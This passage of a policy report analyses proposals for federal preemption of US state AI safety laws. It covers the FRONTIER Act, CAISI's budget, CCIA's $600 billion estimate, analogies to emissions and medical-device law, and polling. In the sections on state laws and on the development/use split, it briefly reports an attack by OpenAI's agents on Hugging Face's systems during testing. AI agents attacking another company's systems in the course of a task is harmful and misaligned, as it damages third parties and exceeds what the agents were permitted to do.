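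The extra money would increase CAISI's budget by about a third but still leave it at less than a quarter of its British counterpart's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work "a little bit better". A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, and that security might help it recruit. But developers could still refuse to submit a model, and the Commerce Secretary would not have to wait for CAISI's tests before issuing an order under the FRONTIER Act. The two bills would fit together better if the FRONTIER Act required the Secretary to ask CAISI for a technical assessment.

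### After the midterms

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond its referral to two House committees. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Saxena reports that the next day Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the separate bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. The Science Committee had approved its part of the package over the summer, but no bill from it had reached the House floor. By 29 November, Broadband Breakfast was describing preemption as a contest for the next Congress.

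Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, so a federal floor is more likely than a ceiling to pass the House. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise, and the new majorities don't change this. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Trahan's version would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed it because it left stricter state laws standing, an override with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

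Democrats must also decide which of them would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help draft and advance legislation.

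The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

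## Should a federal standard override state AI laws?

Most people in the preemption debate accept that the federal government should have some role in preventing an AI catastrophe. They disagree about whether states should be allowed to require more than Congress does, and about how much existing state laws cost.

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells access to it everywhere at little extra cost. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue that national rules suit markets like this, as they do commercial aviation. If Illinois and Texas required different safeguards during training, the developer would have to train two versions or, more likely, follow the stricter rule everywhere.

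One large state can therefore set terms for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California, New York and Illinois laws already amount to a de facto national standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Reason that state experiments work only while their effects stay within the state. He cited California's privacy regulator, whose rules on automated decisions make companies re-engineer products they sell nationwide. Voters in other states who dislike those rules cannot vote for California's legislators.

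But the Ohio voter also gets a safer model if California's rules work. California might regulate too little, because it bears only part of the harm from a disaster that strikes several states and could lose jobs and tax revenue if developers left. Spillovers are a good reason to have a national rule, but they don't show that the rule should be lenient.

Catastrophic risk also involves national security and foreign affairs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* argues that states are ill-equipped to handle either. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive an incident report, but it can't ask the NSA whether a foreign military already has the same cyberweapon. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to attract specialists more easily than states. That advantage is partly hypothetical while CAISI has about $15 million a year.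 At the 1 December panel, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC questioned whether existing federal agencies had the necessary expertise.

President Trump's main argument for a single federal standard is competition with China. In November 2025 he wrote that without one, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", CFO Dive reports. This would be more convincing if state laws delayed new models, but none of the three frontier laws requires anyone to approve a release. The argument applies better to laws states might pass in the future. A law like New York's original bill, which would have barred models that posed an unreasonable risk, could cause delays.

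Differing state rules also cost small firms the most relative to their size. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, estimates in *Startup News Digest 05/15/26* (2026) that complying with each additional state's privacy law could cost thousands of dollars, and it expects AI laws to have a similar effect. If complying with one state's chatbot law cost $10,000 in legal fees, complying with 20 such laws would cost $200,000. That is a fifth of revenue for a start-up that takes in $1 million, but negligible for Google. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, warned at the December panel that some small services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult.

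The frontier laws are a poor example of this problem, because most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) replies that rules for the largest models also affect start-ups that build on them. A developer might, for example, raise prices to cover its audit costs. But a federal law that overrode only the frontier laws would leave small firms subject to nearly all the chatbot and hiring laws they complain about.

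### The case for keeping state laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and none of the three speakers on the December panel expected one soon. Federal policy set by executive order can end quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that President Biden's order on AI coordinated federal policy for only 15 months. California's SB 53 stayed in force throughout 2026, while the Trump administration repeatedly changed its approach to testing.

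States can also try rules before Congress applies them to everyone. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed and more modest ones became law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, and would have put duties on the companies that supplied their computing power. Later bills dropped the shutdown requirement. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from the California and New York bills but kept independent audits in Illinois, so from 2028 other states can see whether those audits work.

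But Illinois will provide only limited evidence. If a developer follows the Illinois rules for every model it sells, people in Indiana will get the same audited models, so comparing the two states won't show whether audits prevent harm. The disasters these laws target are also rare. State experiments can show whether a rule is workable and what it costs, but they are much less useful for measuring how many lives it saves.

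States can also correct a rule without waiting for Congress. Suppose Congress had copied California's SB 53 early in 2026 and barred states from going further. The law would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July. California couldn't have closed the gap, and a federal amendment would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled.

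State attorneys general provide enforcement in addition to the federal government's. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, whereas the Justice Department had twice sided with xAI against state AI laws. CCIA sees a risk that a single hostile attorney general could keep a kind of AI tool out of a whole state. Congress faced a similar choice over food nutrition labels around 1990. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the result as tough national rules that states could enforce but not change.

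Their history also weakens the claim that Congress must act before state laws multiply. In 2016 President Obama signed a law barring state labels on genetically modified food less than a month after Vermont's labelling law took effect, which shows that Congress can move fast when a state rule threatens a national industry. But Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May 2026 that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fu and Phillips-Robins partly agree. They think the best time to preempt is after conflicting state laws start to multiply and before they become entrenched.

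They also point out that Congress normally supplies a federal rule when it overrides state law, and that the Supreme Court requires a federal scheme regulating private conduct. This is another objection to a moratorium without a federal rule. People who want lighter regulation also have reason to be cautious, because a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics have long said of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

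### How CCIA reached $600 billion

CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would improve the federal budget balance by about $600 billion through 2035, with about $39 billion from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

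For the contractors, Wagener started with the roughly $126 billion a year that the government spends on professional services, or about $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive. He then assumed that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20 per cent, and multiplied:

15% × 20% = 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion = $39 billion.

This works only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If half of all workers already use it, a 20 per cent increase adds ten workers in every 100, and the saving halves. Contractors would also have to pass all their savings on to the government. Wagener gives no evidence for the 20 per cent figure.

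For the tax revenue, he used a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. He took the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecast as the economy without preemption. For the economy with preemption, he added a gain that grew to the full 1.5 per cent, or about $660 billion, in 2035. The government collects about 17.3 per cent of GDP, so for each year:

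extra revenue = 0.173 × (GDP with preemption − GDP without it)

The total over the decade is $561 billion. But Penn Wharton's 1.5 per cent is the effect of AI, not of preemption. Attributing all of it to preemption implies that AI would add nothing to economic growth for ten years if states kept their laws, whereas Wagener argues only that adoption would slow.

Penn Wharton's own estimate shows how large this error is. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Penn Wharton projected that generative AI as a whole would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, and called even that projection premature. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because deficits depend on spending as well as taxes. Still, it is hard to see how removing state laws could be worth more to the Treasury than the technology itself.

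Applying Wagener's 20 per cent consistently gives a much smaller number. If preemption increased AI's contribution to GDP by 20 per cent, it would raise roughly $94 billion to $112 billion in extra tax, depending on whether Penn Wharton's forecast already included that increase. With the contractor savings, the total would be about $130 billion to $150 billion. If preemption increased AI's contribution by only 2 per cent, the extra tax would be about $11 billion.

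A more optimistic forecast would raise the figure. CCIA cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of AI's effect on the economy that is nearly seven times Penn Wharton's. CCIA's own total has already moved a great deal, as its earlier version, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), shows:

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
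| Extra adoption because of preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Contractor savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| GDP gain credited to preemption | $120 billion a year | Rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The total more than doubled in six months, mostly because Wagener changed his assumption about GDP. Neither version subtracts anything for harm that state laws might prevent, such as fraud or a billion-dollar cyberattack. Both also assume that Congress would override every state law that singles out AI, so the $600 billion estimate doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act, whose ceiling covers only three subjects related to catastrophic risk.

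### What is known about compliance costs

Other industry estimates have similar problems. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17 per cent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That study covered European rules, and an American firm wouldn't pay the same amount again in every state, because it could reuse much of the work. S&P Global reports that the association's representative conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

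Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection against actual results. An American Enterprise Institute analysis calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours they would need, but this does not replace asking real compliance officers.

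No independent study appears to have measured how state AI laws have affected AI companies, so the best available evidence is a count of the laws. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes preemption, counted 276 AI laws enacted by states from 2023 to 2025, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. Only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the others funded research, set up task forces or confirmed that existing laws on child sexual abuse material cover AI-generated images.

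The count of laws undermines David Sacks's argument, which cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of "50 states going in 50 different directions". But it doesn't measure how much the laws cost, since one badly written law could cost more than 30 good ones.

The state frontier AI laws probably place little burden on the companies they cover, since CSIS finds that major developers already do much of what the laws require. Illinois lets developers meet its safety-plan and audit duties by following recognised federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. Congress could therefore reduce duplication there without overriding the state's law. A researcher could measure the burden in 2027 by asking developers how many hours they spend on each state's filings.

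### Vehicle emissions

California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits too, they asked for national standards. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek a waiver to set stricter ones.

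Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement also helped to raise the federal standard. When the federal government first limited greenhouse-gas emissions from cars in 2010, it set limits close to those California had already written.

The weakness is that California's power depends on who is in office in Washington. After the dispute over one waiver in his first term, Trump signed resolutions in June 2025 revoking three more, including one for the state's plan to phase out new petrol-only cars by 2035. California sued. A manufacturer that had spent years preparing for the stricter standard could no longer be sure it would apply.

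Congress could set a federal standard and let California write a stricter one that other states could copy. A developer would then face at most two sets of rules. Illinois would have to persuade California to adopt its audit requirement or give it up. Congress could write California's exception into the statute, so that no agency would have to approve each California rule.

### Medical devices

In 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women, Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices. It also barred states from setting safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, unless the FDA grants an exemption.

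Whether federal law blocks a state lawsuit over a medical device depends on how closely the FDA has examined the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had allowed on sale because it was similar to an older product. Reviews of that kind took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for full approval. The Supreme Court let the case continue.

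Charles Riegel was hurt when a catheter burst in his artery during heart treatment. The FDA had fully approved the device, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this approval blocked claims under New York law that the catheter's design was unsafe. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's requirements.

The 1976 law gives the maker of an approved device one set of design rules nationwide. It also protects patients in states that would not have had the staff to examine devices themselves. But if the FDA misses a fault, neither a state legislature nor a jury can require a safer design. In 2010 an appeals court relied on *Riegel* to uphold the dismissal of lawsuits over a defibrillator wire that Medtronic had stopped selling because it could fracture.

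A similar federal limit on state AI rules would be easier to defend if a federal body examined each model as thoroughly as the FDA examines a new heart valve. But CAISI's tests are voluntary, the NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors. Unlike the device law, the bill would keep general state laws under which an injured person might sue, but it would stop states from adding to federal safety checks that are much weaker than the FDA's.

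### Washington for development, states for use

A popular compromise would have the federal government regulate how companies build models and states regulate how people use them. Fu and Phillips-Robins call this split a natural place to start. State officials know their local insurance and housing markets, but few know how to test whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, would instead divide responsibility by risk, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks and states handling deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

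Rules on building a model are hard to separate from rules on using one. Colorado's revised law covers a use, automated decisions about people, but it also requires developers to tell their business customers about the categories of training data and the system's known limitations, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026). A bank, for example, needs that information to use the system properly, and only the developer has it.

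A hospital that retrains an open-weight model on its own patient records is both a user of the original and the developer of a new version. The Hugging Face attack is also difficult because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models, which looks like development, but it damaged another company's systems. A state would normally expect to protect a business within its borders from a break-in, whatever stage the attacker's product had reached.

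Giving states responsibility for AI use also doesn't guarantee that anyone will regulate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of MedScan AI, a fictional medical product sold to an American hospital network. No federal rule covers its scheduling function, and a state law would cover it only if the software made a consequential decision about a patient.

Congress could avoid some of these disputes by listing the tasks it is taking over from the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit preemption to specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk and accrediting evaluators. A judge can more easily decide whether a state rule requires a catastrophic-risk test than whether it regulates "development".

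### Who would accept what

The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's public position is a little more flexible. Schruers said in December that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". CCIA also opposes individual state bills and asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, but he signed it. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Representative Lori Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, so it is unclear how much federal regulation it would accept in return for preemption.

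OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to preempt state laws. By September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national safety rules and promising to support state bills until Congress passed those rules (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard.

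OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these laws. It once supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Fortune (2026) raised the suspicion that stricter rules in California might also help OpenAI against its competitors. Even so, the changes OpenAI requested would cover the kind of attack its own agents carried out.

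Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and endorsed SB 53 before it became law. According to CSIS, legislators could adopt Anthropic's proposed transparency framework at the federal, state or international level, which suggests that Anthropic cares more about what the rule requires than about who passes it. The framework was less demanding than the state laws in some respects, and it left out measures to protect models from theft.

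Opponents of the June draft disagree about what would be acceptable. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, opposes any preemption of state power over AI's development or use. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026) reports that Crystal Weise of the federation's technology institute wants protections at every level of government because employers already use AI to manage and monitor workers. EPIC's Butler would accept a national law if it were strong enough.

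Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption if the federal law met the group's minimum conditions. It insists that following the federal rules should not protect a developer from other lawsuits. That would keep preemption from blocking injured people's claims the way *Riegel* blocked many claims by patients injured by medical devices.

Republicans disagree about whether a federal standard should override state AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called stripping states of the power to regulate AI "a subsidy to Big Tech", and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed the 2025 attempt. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana backed the June draft because it would set one standard for developing models while letting states protect children. Daniel Didech, a Democratic sponsor of the Illinois law, sees state laws as a testing ground that makes a federal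 law more likely.

### What voters have been asked

Pollsters have found strong support for regulating AI but have rarely asked about preemption. In the most direct result, from a YouGov poll in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), 57 per cent of respondents opposed using the annual defence bill to block states from regulating AI, and 19 per cent supported it. Trump voters opposed the idea by 43 per cent to 25, with 32 per cent unsure.

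The institute commissioned the poll, and its announcement doesn't include the full question. Some respondents may have objected to putting AI policy in a defence bill, and the proposal had no clear federal replacement for state laws. The result is decent evidence of public opposition to that plan, but weak evidence of how people would view a strict national law.

The University of Maryland asked voters in 28 competitive congressional districts about a new federal agency that would enforce regulations and "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems". In Colorado's 8th district, 84 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats supported it. The same percentages wanted new AI programs to pass a government-designed test before release. Neither question, as Colorado Politics reports them, mentioned state laws.

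A May poll reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) asked voters who should have "a great deal of responsibility" for AI. Fifty-four per cent named the technology industry, 51 per cent the federal government and 39 per cent state governments. Voters could choose more than one, so someone who named the federal government might still want states to set stricter rules.

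In an October poll, nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia said the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll the next month, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

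A more useful question would be whether states should still be allowed to go further if a federal law made testing mandatory. Someone who wants the government to test every new model could reasonably answer either way, depending on whether they trusted the federal agency to test them well.
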